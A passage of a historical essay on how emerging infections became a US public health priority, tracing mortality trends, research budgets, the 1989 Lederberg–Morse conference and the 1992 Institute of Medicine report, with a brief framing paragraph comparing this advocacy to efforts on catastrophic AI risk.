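# How emerging infections became a public health priority, and what carries over to catastrophic AI risk

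## Infectious disease in American medicine before 1989

An emerging infection is an infectious disease that is new in a population, or one whose incidence has recently risen or threatens to rise. Examples include HIV, Ebola and drug-resistant tuberculosis. New diseases have appeared for as long as there have been cities, but it was only in 1989 that a small group of scientists, mostly American, began promoting emerging infections as a category. By about 2005 the category had its own journal, budget lines and a firm place on the agenda of the World Health Organization (WHO). *Emerging Infectious Diseases and Disease Emergence*, by the historians Alves Duarte da Silva and Skotnes-Brown (2023), reports that in the two decades before that campaign, many American and West European scientists thought vaccination, sanitation and antibiotics had brought infectious disease under control. They expected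 people in the West to die mainly of cancer, heart disease and the degenerative conditions of old age.

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI systems, through misuse or loss of human control, cause deaths or damage on the scale of a major disaster or worse. People who worry about it want governments to act before such a disaster happens. The microbiologists of 1989 wanted much the same for epidemics, and to a large extent they got it. How much of their success carries over to AI depends partly on what they faced, which was a confident medical profession with good evidence for its views.

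### The fall in deaths

Infection caused at least 37 percent of American deaths in 1900, 6.8 percent in 1950 and 2.8 percent in 1989, according to Joshua Lederberg's *AIDS Pandemic Provokes Alarming Reassessments Of Infectious Disease*. Lederberg, a Nobel-winning bacterial geneticist, became the leading promoter of the new category of emerging infections, so he had no motive to exaggerate the decline. He also warned readers not to rely too heavily on the figures, since infection plays a part in many chronic illnesses and researchers had yet to find the infectious cause of others.

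The 1989 figure looks low. *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), attributes 4.5 percent of deaths in 1997 to pneumonia, influenza and HIV alone. ContagionLive's *Researchers Highlight Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the US* gives 5.4 percent for 1980 to 2014 as a whole. Lederberg probably left out many of the pneumonia deaths among old people. Death rates are easier to compare than shares of all deaths, because they don't depend on how many people die of other causes. *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States During the 20th Century* (Armstrong, Conn and Pinner, 1999) reports 797 infectious deaths per 100,000 people in 1900 and 36 in 1980, a fall of more than 95 percent. The rate fell fastest from 1938 to 1952, by 8.2 percent a year, or about 70 percent over the fourteen years.

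Much of the early work against infectious disease was sanitation. By 1900, 40 of the 45 states had health departments, and over the following decades states and cities chlorinated drinking water, treated sewage and policed food handling, while better housing reduced crowding. Tuberculosis deaths fell steeply before any antibiotic worked against the disease. CDC puts the American death rate at 194 per 100,000 in 1900 and 46 in 1940, a fall of about three quarters that coincided with improvements in housing and hygiene and with tuberculosis control programmes. In 1943 Selman Waksman's team at Rutgers University isolated streptomycin, the first antibiotic effective against tuberculosis in humans, and between 1945 and 1955 the rate fell by a further three quarters or so, from 39.9 to 9.1.

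Vaccines helped children most, who had accounted for 40 percent of deaths from the leading infections of 1900. A combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough came into use in 1949, and the Salk polio vaccine in 1955. The Vaccination Assistance Act of 1962 set up a federally coordinated vaccination programme. By the end of the century, diphtheria, polio, measles and several other once-common diseases had almost disappeared from the country.

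Experts disagreed, sometimes bitterly, about what had caused the decline. The British physician Thomas McKeown argued in two widely read books of 1976 that better nutrition explained most of it and medical treatment rather little. If he was right, the gains looked likely to last as long as the country stayed rich. But if they came from drugs, resistance could undo them, and resistance to streptomycin had been a substantial problem from the start.

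### Beliefs behind the optimism

Writers on this period often quote a line attributed to William Stewart, Surgeon General in the late 1960s, but researchers have failed to trace it to him. Better-documented statements are more careful. Waksman wrote in 1964 that the "final chapter" of the fight against tuberculosis seemed to be at hand. In a 1972 textbook, the Australian Nobel laureate Macfarlane Burnet and his co-author David White forecast that the future of infectious disease would be "very dull". The fuller quotation in van Doorn (2014), *Emerging infectious diseases*, shows that their forecast assumed that "no major catastrophes occur". They also allowed for the unexpected emergence of some dangerous new infection, but remarked that nothing of the sort had happened in the past fifty years. This was roughly right for the rich world between 1920 and 1970, but fifty years was a short sample,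 and perhaps a lucky one, on which to base a forecast.

The historian Frank Snowden has tried to explain why such forecasts seemed scientific rather than hopeful. In his account, which Alves Duarte da Silva and Skotnes-Brown summarise, experts believed in "microbial fixity", the idea that future threats would come from diseases that science already knew. They also expected diseases to grow milder over time. They reasoned that a germ that kills its host quickly loses the chance to spread, so natural selection should favour milder strains until microbe and host could coexist.

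The second belief has something to it, and a simple model shows where it goes wrong. Suppose each infected host passes the disease on to

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta N}{\mu + \alpha + \gamma}$$

others, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission, $N$ the number of susceptible hosts, $\mu$ their ordinary death rate, $\gamma$ the rate of recovery and $\alpha$ the extra death rate that the disease causes. If $\beta$ has nothing to do with $\alpha$, then $R_0$ is highest when $\alpha$ is zero, and selection should indeed produce harmless germs. But the processes that kill a host often spread the infection too. In that case $\beta$ rises with $\alpha$, and the best value of $\alpha$ for the microbe can sit well above zero. The ecologists Roy Anderson and Robert May set this out in *Coevolution of Hosts and Parasites* (1982), using the rabbit disease myxomatosis. After its release in Australia in 1950 the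 virus did become less deadly, but the strains that came to dominate still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

A third idea, the "epidemiologic transition", usually gets more blame for complacency about infectious disease than it deserves. Abdel Omran, an Egyptian-born epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, published it in 1971. He divided history into an age of pestilence and famine, an age of receding pandemics, and an age of "degenerative and man-made diseases" in which mortality settles at a low level. This sequence seems to justify complacency, but Weisz and Olszynko-Gryn (2009), in *The Theory of Epidemiologic Transition*, reviewed Omran's writings and found that his real subject was birth control. He wanted health services, rather than demographers, to run family planning in poor countries, so he needed a theory in which health mattered to population growth. *An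 inflection point in global public health*, which is more favorable to the theory, also calls him an accidental icon.

Weisz and Olszynko-Gryn searched a large citation database and found that only three articles in epidemiology journals and one in a public health journal had cited Omran's paper before 1990. They suggest that it attracted little notice because, on chronic disease, Omran was repeating what most people already believed. His paper is therefore decent evidence that people held this belief, though it does little to show why they held it.

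The eradication campaigns probably did more. Their promoters held that countries could together eliminate a chosen disease from the whole human population, and in 1977, after a decade-long effort in 33 countries, smallpox was gone. But smallpox was an unusually easy target, because the virus has no animal reservoir, nearly every case is visible on the skin, and the vaccine is stable and gives long protection. Malaria was harder to eradicate, since mosquitoes spread it, many carriers show no symptoms, and no vaccine existed. By the end of the 1960s WHO's malaria eradication programme had failed at great expense, partly because mosquitoes became resistant to DDT.

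In 1979 Julius Richmond, then Surgeon General, still described infections as the "predecessors" of the degenerative diseases that replace them, a phrase that Butler (2012), in *Infectious disease emergence and global change*, takes from Snowden. It is harder to tell how widely doctors shared this view, because the strongest claims of complacency come from later writers who wanted more attention paid to infection and so had an interest in making earlier attitudes look foolish. *The 20th century re-emergence of epidemic infectious diseases*, a 2012 article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, dates the declaration of victory to the 1960s and describes decades of apathy after it. When CDC wrote in 1999 that success had bred complacency, it cited the report with which Lederberg and his colleagues had launched their campaign.

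The historian Mitchell Hammond limits the optimism about infectious disease to Western countries, and Lederberg pointed out that most of the world's population had never been free of malaria, tuberculosis and diarrhoeal disease. The consensus was real but narrower than is often claimed. It held that infection had become a minor cause of death in rich countries and that the most exciting research was in other fields.

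### Where the money went

American work on infection depended mainly on two federal agencies. CDC, which began in Atlanta in 1946 as the successor to a wartime malaria programme, handled surveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of disease reports to guide action by health authorities. Doctors and laboratories reported certain diseases to their state health department, which passed the counts on to CDC. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded research through a set of institutes, most of which specialised in an organ or a group of diseases. The institute responsible for infection was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which took that name in 1955 and grew partly out of a Montana laboratory that studied Rocky Mountain spotted fever (Gonsalves 2012, *AIDS Research at the NIH*).

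A third body, the Institute of Medicine (IOM), had neither laboratories nor grants to give. It was the medical arm of the US National Academies, founded in 1970, and it convened committees of experts who wrote reports for the government. (It is now the National Academy of Medicine.)

NIAID's funding fell well behind that of the other institutes in the early 1970s and then partly caught up, according to NIH's annual appropriations figures.

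| Appropriation, $ million | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 | Change 1970–75 | Change 1975–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIAID | 97 | 119 | 215 | +23% | +80% |
| National Cancer Institute | 181 | 692 | 1,000 | +281% | +45% |
| National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute | 161 | 325 | 527 | +102% | +62% |
| All institutes with figures for the year | 962 | 1,911 | 3,182 | +99% | +67% |

Consumer prices rose by about 39 percent from 1970 to 1975, so NIAID lost more than a tenth of its purchasing power while the institutes together gained a good deal. (Gonsalves gives NIAID a slightly larger budget for 1970, $104 million, which would reduce its growth to 15 percent and make the loss larger.) Cancer research accounts for much of the gap. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, and the cancer institute's budget almost quadrupled in five years. The combined budget of the other institutes, including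 NIAID, grew by 56 percent.

After 1975 the trend reversed. NIAID's budget grew faster than that of the institutes as a whole, and faster than the budgets for cancer or heart disease. By 1980, before AIDS was known, it had slightly more purchasing power than in 1970. The figures for 1970 to 1975 alone therefore exaggerate the neglect. The budgets are also a rough measure of work on infection, since NIAID funded allergy research too, and the cancer institute ran a large programme on viruses that might cause tumours.

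Based on the mortality figures, it's hard to call the shift towards chronic disease a mistake. Even in 1975, when its share was lowest, NIAID received 6 percent of the institutes' money, while infectious disease accounted for somewhere between 6.8 and 2.8 percent of deaths by Lederberg's count. Dividing research money in proportion to deaths would have given NIAID about the same share.

Budgeting by recent death counts made sense only if one believed that nothing like the 1918 influenza would come again. Last year's deaths are a fair guide to next year's for heart disease, whose toll changes slowly, but deaths from infection can rise suddenly. The 1918 influenza killed about 500,000 Americans in less than a year, and Armstrong and colleagues found that infectious disease deaths varied considerably from year to year even outside that pandemic. The average over a quiet period is therefore a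 poor guide to the worst case, which accounts for much of the expected harm.

### The people who disagreed

Some people doubted that medicine would defeat infectious disease. René Dubos, a former student of Waksman who had discovered an antibiotic himself, argued in *Mirage of Health* (1959) that a life free of disease was an illusion, because every change in how people live exposes them to new hazards. In 1967, Marburg virus killed seven people in Europe after laboratory staff handled infected monkeys, and Lederberg treated the outbreak as a near miss for mankind in a newspaper column the next year. The medical historian Mirko Grmek proposed in 1969 that the diseases of a population form an equilibrium which outside shocks can upset. William McNeill's *Plagues and Peoples* (1976) applied a similar idea to empires and trade routes. All of them had predecessors in an older school of disease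 ecologists who had worked in colonial settings. Alves Duarte da Silva and Skotnes-Brown note that Western health campaigns had mostly overlooked those ecologists' findings.

McNeill found many readers, but most Western epidemiologists of the time worked on heart disease, cancer and diabetes, according to Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes* (1997). His history of the Black Death included no request for funding, and it's not obvious what he could have asked epidemiologists to do.

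Richard Krause was better placed because he directed NIAID from 1975 to 1984, which gave him money, staff and regular hearings before Congress. In *The Restless Tide* (1981), he argued that microbes remained a threat because they keep varying and human habits keep giving them opportunities to spread. Nearly the same argument prevailed a decade later. NIAID's budget did well in his first years, though probably not because of this argument, and little changed outside the institute.

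Political scientists have terms that help explain why a sound argument can fail to produce action. John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the federal government about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run more or less separately: problems that officials recognise, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. A policy window is a short period when the three coincide and someone with a proposal ready can get it adopted. Much also depends on framing, or what kind of problem an issue is presented as, because that decides who must act. Kingdon's example was public transport for disabled people. If it is treated as a transport problem, a city might run a van service, but if it is treated as a matter of civil rights, the city has to rebuild its subway stations. In *After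 Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare harms, such as earthquakes and oil spills, that the public and officials learn about at the same time. His definition includes events that only reveal the possibility of greater harm in the future, so a near miss can qualify. He also found that such events change little where no organised group is ready to use them.

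Krause had a recognised office and a thesis, but he had no name for the problem that would group Legionnaires' disease, resistant gonorrhoea and African haemorrhagic fevers together, and no worked-out list of measures for Congress to fund. The last focusing event had also gone badly. In February 1976 a new influenza virus of swine origin killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. CDC proposed vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford, who faced an election that year, agreed. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never arrived. Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder, and the government stopped the programme in December. The director of CDC lost his job soon afterwards. Officials who had watched this had good reason to be wary of later warnings about a virus that had so far killed almost nobody.

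Timing also hurt Krause. In Armstrong and colleagues' series, the American death rate from infection was lowest in 1980. *The Restless Tide* came out in 1981, the year doctors described the first cases of AIDS.

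## The 1989 conference and the 1992 Institute of Medicine report

AIDS ended the confidence of the 1970s about infection, but it did not make anyone responsible for the next new disease. The campaign to change that began with a concern about laboratory safety. In 1987 hantaviruses, which rodents carry and which can cause fatal bleeding fevers in people, were turning up in laboratory rats in Europe and elsewhere. Joshua Lederberg, by then president of Rockefeller University in New York, wondered whether laboratory staff were at risk. At a faculty holiday party he asked Stephen Morse, a Rockefeller virologist who studied a mouse herpesvirus. Morse knew little about hantaviruses, according to Christine Mlot's (2021) account in the University of Wisconsin's alumni magazine, but within weeks he had sent Lederberg a two-page letter about what he called "emerging viruses". Lederberg replied with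 a memo asking for "high level policy attention" to them.

Morse was a junior scientist and could hardly have got such attention alone, but Lederberg had a better chance. He had won the Nobel Prize at 33 and, according to *In Memoriam* (Hughes and Drotman, 2008), advised nine presidents on science. With Lederberg's backing, Morse and John LaMontagne of NIAID organised a conference. The sponsors were Rockefeller University and two parts of NIH: NIAID and the Fogarty International Center, which supports research abroad.

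Morse chaired the two-day conference, which opened on 1 May 1989 at the Hotel Washington in Washington, D.C. More than 200 people attended, according to *Security, Disease, Commerce* (King, 2002), a study of the campaign's ideas. They included D. A. Henderson, who had led the smallpox eradication programme, and the virologists Robert Shope and Frank Fenner. Some of the earlier dissenters also contributed. Richard Krause introduced Lederberg's keynote address, and William McNeill wrote on the history of epidemics and Robert May on the ecology of viruses and their hosts for the conference book, *Emerging Viruses*, which Oxford University Press published in 1993.

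In that address, *Viruses and Humankind*, Lederberg (1989) complained that the world's main health authorities were still inclined to sit back and wait. He knew of many symposia on particular viruses but none on how new ones arise. He accepted that natural selection favours milder infections in the long run, which had reassured an earlier generation, but he took little comfort from it. He said a new virus would probably do no worse to people than myxomatosis had done to Australian rabbits, but that would leave only a few percent of people alive, and he doubted that a society could function with so few.

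Lederberg worried much less about bacteria than about viruses. He expected new antibiotics to "certainly outpace" resistance if someone funded the work, so he saw viruses as humanity's only real competitors. Three years later, he co-chaired a report that treated drug-resistant bacteria as part of the same threat, so the category of emerging infections had broadened considerably since the conference.

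### Viral traffic

Much of the conference was about whether new viral diseases come from viruses mutating into new forms or from existing viruses reaching people in new ways. Lederberg's address leaned towards the first view, warning of viruses that "learn new tricks", while Morse took the second. In *Emerging Viruses*, Morse (1991) gave the name "viral traffic" to the movement of existing viruses from animals to humans, and from small or isolated groups of people to larger ones.

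The process has two steps. First, a change in how people live brings them into contact with a virus that circulates in an animal, often a rodent. Argentine haemorrhagic fever, for example, appeared when a new farming practice put people close to infected rodents. The virus then needs a route from the first few patients to many others, such as migration to a city, air travel or blood transfusion. Years can pass between the two steps. Morse thought HIV fitted this pattern, because the virus had relatives and parallels in nature and the "highways" open to it had changed.

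An outbreak in Venezuela soon provided an example. In the autumn of 1989, doctors in the farming district of Guanarito began to see patients with fever and bleeding, and diagnosed dengue. They recorded 104 cases between May 1990 and March 1991, and more than a quarter of these patients died. A Yale laboratory tested blood samples for dengue virus and found none. A member of its staff happened to visit Caracas while collecting dengue samples for another project, and brought back spleen cultures from two of the dead. The cultures contained an unknown virus, of a family that rodents usually carry. The discovery owed much to luck. Nobody had yet identified the animal source when the IOM's committee described the case in 1992, so the link to farming was still a guess.

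The committee agreed with Morse. Its chapter on causes, *Factors in Emergence* (Institute of Medicine, 1992), concludes that environmental change probably accounts for most emerging diseases, and that influenza is the best of rather few documented cases in which a new viral variant was responsible. This conclusion rests partly on missing evidence, since nobody had studied most viruses closely enough to see them change. Influenza is also an important exception because it had caused the worst pandemic of the century, so traffic may well explain most new diseases but not most of the expected deaths.

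Still, Morse's idea had a practical advantage over the alternative. Nobody can predict when a mutation will occur, but a government can find out where a dam is being built or which animals an importer is bringing in. Morse concluded that if human actions often cause emergence, people bear more responsibility for it than they had supposed and can perhaps do more about it. He proposed "microbial impact assessments" for this purpose. The committee added that even a newly evolved microbe probably starts in one place and spreads along the same routes, so early detection is useful whichever theory is right.

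### What counts as emerging

King credits Morse with the term "emerging viruses", but diseases had been called "emerging" before then. *Redefining disease emergence to improve prioritization and macro-ecological analyses* (Rosenthal, Ostfeld and colleagues, 2015) traced "emerging disease" in titles back to the 1950s, when it mostly referred to livestock. A 1962 paper called equine piroplasmosis, a blood infection of horses, "another emerging disease". A 1971 review listed cholera, gonorrhoea, malaria and several other diseases as emerging in humans, but did not define the term.

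After 1989, the word "emerging" came to stand for a class of diseases with shared causes. HIV spreads through sex and blood, Ebola through contact with the sick, and hantaviruses through dust from rodent droppings, while resistant tuberculosis was an old disease that had stopped responding to drugs. Specialists in these infections had little reason to seek funding together until they agreed that travel, crowding, land clearance and weak health services lay behind all of them. They could then make one request, for a system to detect and respond to any unusual infection. An outbreak of any one disease also strengthened the case for that system, an advantage Krause had lacked in 1981.

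Howard Temin, a Nobel laureate who spoke at the conference, advised Morse to say exactly what an emerging virus was. Several definitions followed.

| Year | Definition by | What counts as emerging |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | First IOM committee | A clinically distinct condition whose incidence in humans has increased |
| 1994 | CDC | An infectious disease whose incidence has increased in the past two decades or threatens to increase soon |
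| 1995 | Morse | An infection that is new in a population, or is rapidly becoming more common or more widespread |
| 2003 | Second IOM committee | A newly recognised disease, or a known one whose reported incidence is rising in some place or group |

Under CDC's wording, a disease can count as emerging before it has increased. This suits an agency that wants to act early, but it leaves open who decides what "threatens". The 2003 wording refers to recognition and to reported cases, so a disease can count as emerging because doctors have become better at diagnosing it. This was already true in practice in 1992. Roughly a third of the fifty or so entries in the first committee's tables list better detection or recognition among the causes of emergence. One of them is the bacterium behind most stomach ulcers, which had presumably been causing ulcers all along.

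Definitions also affect research findings. Rosenthal and colleagues compare two well-known attempts to count emerging microbes. One left out microbes that scientists had merely discovered, and found that viruses and protozoa were especially likely to emerge. The other, published in 2008, counted every drug-resistant strain as a separate event and found more bacterial events than viral ones. When Rosenthal and colleagues re-examined 80 events from the second study, half viral and half bacterial, they found evidence of increasing illness or death in only 31. They would reserve the term "emerging" for diseases that are doing more harm or spreading to new areas. They would put Jamestown Canyon virus, with 15 reported American cases since 2004, in a lower class that calls for surveillance but no large response.

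They complain that a vague category makes it hard to set priorities, but other critics objected to the priorities it led to. Alves Duarte da Silva and Skotnes-Brown summarise several of these critics. Paul Farmer, a physician and anthropologist, argued in 1996 that the definition treated emergence as a more or less random biological event and paid too little attention to poverty and inequality. Lorna Weir and Eric Mykhalovskiy, who thought the concept had been very successful in changing institutions, pointed out that funders had favoured emerging diseases over the endemic ones that kill more steadily in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The definition did not strictly require this, since malaria counted as emerging in the 1992 tables. But funders who use a term that means "new or rising" will tend to give less money to long-established diseases with steady death rates.

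King thinks the flexibility helps explain why the idea spread, because scientists, journalists and defence officials could each stress the part that suited them. This seems right, since the campaign had to build a coalition before it had to rank the threats, and a strict definition would have left out many of the people whose support it wanted.

### How the report came about

The IOM started the report itself, without a request from government. According to the preface of *Emerging Infections* (Lederberg, Shope and Oaks, 1992), the report grew out of the concern about complacency that scientists had voiced at the conference and elsewhere. An IOM board decided to take up the subject, and in mid-1989 the institute approved a proposal and looked for sponsors. NIAID's contribution began in September 1990, and NIAID described it as support for an "unsolicited proposal", according to the entry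 in Grantome, a database of research grants.

Four of the seven sponsors were federal: CDC, NIAID, the Fogarty center and the Army's medical research command. The other three were the Rockefeller Foundation, the Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust and Lederle-Praxis Laboratories, a vaccine manufacturer.

The committee had 19 members and first met in February 1991. Lederberg co-chaired it with Shope, who ran Yale's laboratory for insect-borne viruses, and Morse was a member. Most of the others were university scientists, in fields from food safety to medical entomology, and one, Dean Jamison, was an economist. Government officials were heavily involved, though not as members. Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, and twelve people from CDC gave presentations, and Army and CDC scientists helped write background papers. The full committee met only four times in 18 months, while four task forces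 worked on bacteria, viruses, parasites and fungi, and policy.

The committee limited its scope early on. It left out biological warfare, which another Academy panel was studying, and confined its recommendations to American public health, although it accepted that it could not discuss the subject without looking abroad. It also noted that many members had ties to the biotechnology industry, but did not regard these as conflicts of interest because it would not be recommending particular products. That reasoning is somewhat weak, because the committee went on to suggest that the government guarantee purchases from vaccine makers, which would help the whole industry, including one of the committee's own sponsors. Such guarantees may still be justified, but a sceptical official could fairly have raised the point.

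According to Lederberg's (2004) list of his own publications, the IOM released the report on 15 October 1992, almost three and a half years after the conference. It went into a second printing the next month and a third in December 1993.

### The six factors, with dengue as an example

The committee chose not to organise the report by disease. It thought that the next major threat might well be a microbe nobody had yet recognised, as HIV had been, and a list of known dangers would be of little help against that. Instead it grouped its examples under six "factors in emergence":

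1. changes in where people live and how they behave
2. new technology and industrial methods
3. economic growth and new uses of land
4. travel and trade between countries
5. evolution of the microbes themselves
6. lapses in public health measures

The committee used dengue mainly to illustrate the first factor, but it illustrates all six. The virus has four types, and mosquitoes carry it from person to person. A first infection usually brings fever and aches. The severe form, dengue haemorrhagic fever, occurs in people who have caught two or more types and can kill through bleeding and shock. Doctors first recognised an epidemic of it in Manila in 1953. Countries reported an average of about 30,000 cases a year from 1956 onwards, but nearly 268,000 a year from 1986 to 1990. Better reporting may account for some of the increase.

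The first factor was the movement of people into tropical cities. Dengue virus does not survive long in a human host, so it persists best where many people without immunity live close together and the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* is common. Economic development made this worse, because cities grew faster than their water supply and waste collection, and *Aedes aegypti* breeds in any container that holds rainwater. Discarded car tyres are among the best containers for this, because they catch water however they land and seldom harbour fish or frogs that might eat the larvae. The United States alone threw away about 250 million tyres a year.

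Travel and trade spread both the mosquito and the virus. A second species that carries dengue, *Aedes albopictus*, reached the United States in 1985 in a shipment of used tyres from Japan. Infected travellers took the four types of virus from region to region, so that more people caught a second type and became severely ill. Public health measures had also lapsed. Parts of South and Central America had once got rid of *Aedes aegypti*, but the mosquito came back and dengue followed. An epidemic of the severe form in Cuba in 1981 killed 158 people.

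Of the committee's factors, microbial change explains the least about dengue's emergence. The virus evolved into four types, which make a vaccine difficult to develop, but the committee's account doesn't rely on a recent mutation. Dengue therefore fits Morse's theory well. Microbial change would matter much more in explaining drug-resistant tuberculosis.

The list is weak as a theory. Its factors overlap (used tyres could go under industry or commerce), and the committee did not weight them, so nobody could use them to calculate where the next disease would appear. The committee conceded that such prediction was difficult and perhaps impossible. The list was more useful as a guide for officials, because each factor pointed to something that a government already inspected, licensed or paid for. Officials could also use it to see where the danger was small. For example, the committee thought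 an epidemic of dengue haemorrhagic fever unlikely in the United States, because houses there had window screens and there were fewer discarded containers than in many tropical cities.

### The recommendations

The report's last chapter, *Addressing the Threats* (National Academies Press), pairs most of its criticisms with a request to a particular body. These are the main criticisms and requests.

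| Gap | Request | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks of diseases that are not on the official list can go unnoticed | A strategy for stronger state and federal surveillance, perhaps with a telephone hotline for doctors | CDC or an interagency committee |
| Only about 120 hospitals report infections caught in hospital | More hospitals, a more typical sample, and data on resistance to antiviral drugs | CDC |
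| No single source of data on infectious disease | One computerised database | Public Health Service |
| American laboratories abroad have closed | At least the current funding for those that remain | Department of Defense |
| No global system looks for new diseases | American leadership in setting one up | US delegates to WHO's assembly |
| Too few field epidemiologists | A larger Epidemic Intelligence Service, CDC's two-year training scheme | CDC |
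| Little money for research on prevention and control | Revival of a grant programme that ended in 1973 | CDC |
| Poor understanding of why diseases emerge | More, and better coordinated, research | NIH |
| Emergency approval of pesticides takes too long | A faster procedure and a stockpile | Environmental Protection Agency |

The committee first criticized disease surveillance. States passed reports of 49 diseases to CDC, mostly voluntarily, but a new disease could not be on that list. In a trial over five months in 1990, nine states looked for outbreaks of unlisted diseases and reported 233, with 6,241 cases. The committee said it did not know whether a global surveillance system in the late 1960s or early 1970s would have limited the damage from HIV.

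It called for a global network that could notice clusters of unusual illness, identify the microbe in a laboratory, circulate the results and send help. The precedent was the smallpox campaign. When that campaign began in 1967, health services were reporting fewer than one smallpox case in a hundred. Teams of two to four people then visited clinics regularly to collect weekly reports and deal with outbreaks, and reporting improved. The analogy is limited because those teams were looking for a single known disease.

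The committee asked NIH to study the microbes, hosts, insects and environmental conditions involved in emergence, and endorsed a plan that a NIAID task force had finished in January 1992. Its vaccine proposals were bolder. Manufacturers avoided vaccines because profits were low, safety rules were strict and injured patients could sue, and a vaccine against a disease that might never spread was an even worse investment. The committee therefore recommended stockpiles of selected vaccines and a "surge" capacity to develop and produce a new one quickly in an emergency. It suggested that the government could either pay companies to maintain this capacity, through purchase guarantees modelled on farm loans, or build its own plants, modelled on the national laboratories, but it did not choose between the two.

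The recommendation on drugs was the vaguest. Doctors, researchers and four federal agencies were supposed to discourage unnecessary use of antibiotics, watch for resistance and speed up the development of new drugs, so it was hard to say afterwards who had failed to act.

Coordination was a theme throughout the chapter. CDC, NIH, the Department of Defense and the Department of Agriculture all did some surveillance, but nobody was in charge of the overall effort. The committee wanted either CDC or a new interagency body to coordinate it. It cited the December 1991 federal task force on drug-resistant tuberculosis as a model. The task force's plan gave each activity a responsible organisation and a deadline.

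The committee asked only "cautiously" for more money to do all this. In its economic argument, it noted that the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had killed 90,000 Americans, with direct medical costs of more than three times NIAID's 1992 budget. It also estimated that each dollar spent on controlling tuberculosis saved three or four. These figures show that epidemics are expensive and that one established programme paid for itself. But they are little help in estimating the return on a system for detecting diseases that nobody has seen, which was the main thing the committee wanted to build.

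### Why officials could use it

Lederberg's name and the Academy's procedures gave the report authority. Reviewers outside the committee had checked it, and Lederberg (1993) wrote in *Crowded at the Summit* that the members had "promptly reached unanimity" that these threats needed public and political attention. Officials who quoted the report were therefore quoting a settled expert view, and no rival panel had contradicted it.

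It also mattered that the recommendations were specific. An agency head could put a recommendation that CDC restart a grant programme it had dropped in 1973 straight into a budget request, but could do little with a general warning that microbes are dangerous. In Kingdon's terms, the committee had filled the stream of proposals, which had been nearly empty when Krause made his case.

The agencies also liked the report, unsurprisingly, since they had helped pay for it and many of its requests were for more of what they already did. On 1 March 1991, two weeks into the committee's work, the director of the Center for Infectious Diseases at the Centers for Disease Control (1991) wrote to Lederberg. He applauded the study, listed his staff's discoveries and offered help of any kind. He also admitted to "substantial fiscal woes" but denied critics' claims that CDC was unprepared. It is much easier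 for an agency in that position to respond to a report from the Academy than to publish one on its own weaknesses and ask for money to fix them.

This makes the report's independent effect harder to judge, because the agencies had probably already wanted to do some of what they did afterwards. It doesn't mean that the committee wrote what the agencies told it to. For instance, the Army medical research command's copy of *Microbial Threats to Health* (Bulger, Lederberg and colleagues, 1992) came with a notice that the findings were not the Army's official position.

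An earlier IOM report offers a rough comparison. In 1988 *The Future of Public Health* described the American public health system as a "hodgepodge" in disarray. It found many of the same weaknesses as the 1992 report, yet the 1992 committee saw little improvement in the four years since. The Academy's prestige was evidently not enough to bring about change. The later report had a named threat, a list of specific requests, and better timing. AIDS was still spreading, and drug-resistant tuberculosis became a public emergency in New York while the committee was meeting. Two reports are too few to show which of these made the difference, but the preface to *Emerging Infections* opens with HIV, and the argument probably would not have had as much influence without it.

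Evidence for the report's influence comes mostly from people who took part. James Hughes, who directed CDC's infectious disease centre, said in 2001 that the report had helped to shape the agency's first plan for emerging infections, published in 1994. In their obituary of Lederberg, Hughes and Drotman credit it with a "profound impact" on CDC, NIAID and the Department of Defense, but obituaries tend to praise their subjects' work, and both men had worked for CDC. As a more concrete result, the White House's science council set up an interagency working group on emerging infections, chaired by the director of CDC, which was close to what the committee had asked for.

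### Keeping the subject alive

People usually forget reports soon after they are released. Lederberg and his colleagues avoided this by creating venues where people would keep discussing emerging infections, whether or not there was an outbreak.

One was the IOM's Forum on Emerging Infections, now the Forum on Microbial Threats. Lederberg was the main force behind it and chaired it until 2002. It brought together people from universities, federal agencies, medicine, agriculture, national security and the drug industry for regular workshops. The first workshop report, *Orphans and Incentives* (1997), dealt with cooperation between government and industry, a problem the 1992 committee had left open. By King's count, nine of its participants came from pharmaceutical companies, six from universities and five from the federal government. The forum couldn't compel anyone to act, but it kept officials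 and manufacturers talking about vaccines that still had no market.

CDC launched the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases* in January 1995. In its first issue, Morse (1995) set out his definition and argued that researchers could identify specific causes in virtually all cases of emergence. Lederberg recruited members for the editorial board, encouraged authors and supported the journal's application for early listing in national databases. Without that listing, few researchers would have found its articles. The journal helped young scientists who studied hantaviruses or resistant bacteria publish as specialists in emerging infections and build careers in that field.

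In 1996, at the urging of three medical editors, 36 journals in 21 countries gave all or part of an issue to emerging and re-emerging infections. Two years later CDC held the first International Conference on Emerging Infectious Diseases in Atlanta, where Lederberg gave the opening plenary talk. The mood had changed since the 1989 conference. According to Relias Media's *Emerging infections threaten 21st century global village*, Fauci told the audience that it was time to show what they could do with their "newfound faith and resources".

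A second IOM committee, chaired by Lederberg and the physician Margaret Hamburg, published *Microbial Threats to Health* in March 2003. The report took a more global view than the first and called for human and animal medicine to work more closely together. It expanded the six factors to thirteen and gave poverty and social inequality their own entry, which partly met Farmer's objection. The new list also included "intent to harm", which the first committee had left to others.

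The report appeared less than a week after WHO's first global alert about severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), so the committee had a finished set of proposals ready when the world's attention turned to a new disease. Morse used the outbreak to judge progress since the conference. In *Viral Traffic on the Move*, published that summer in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he praised how quickly laboratories had found the likely virus, but judged that surveillance was still fragmented, as the committee had complained in 1992. Some doctors in southern China and Hong Kong had apparently known of unusual cases and warned nobody. He thought that if SARS had spread as easily as influenza, it would have reached almost every country before the response began.

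A coronavirus caused SARS. Neither the 1989 conference nor the book that came out of it had discussed that family of viruses.

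## Journalists, best-selling books and a misattributed quotation

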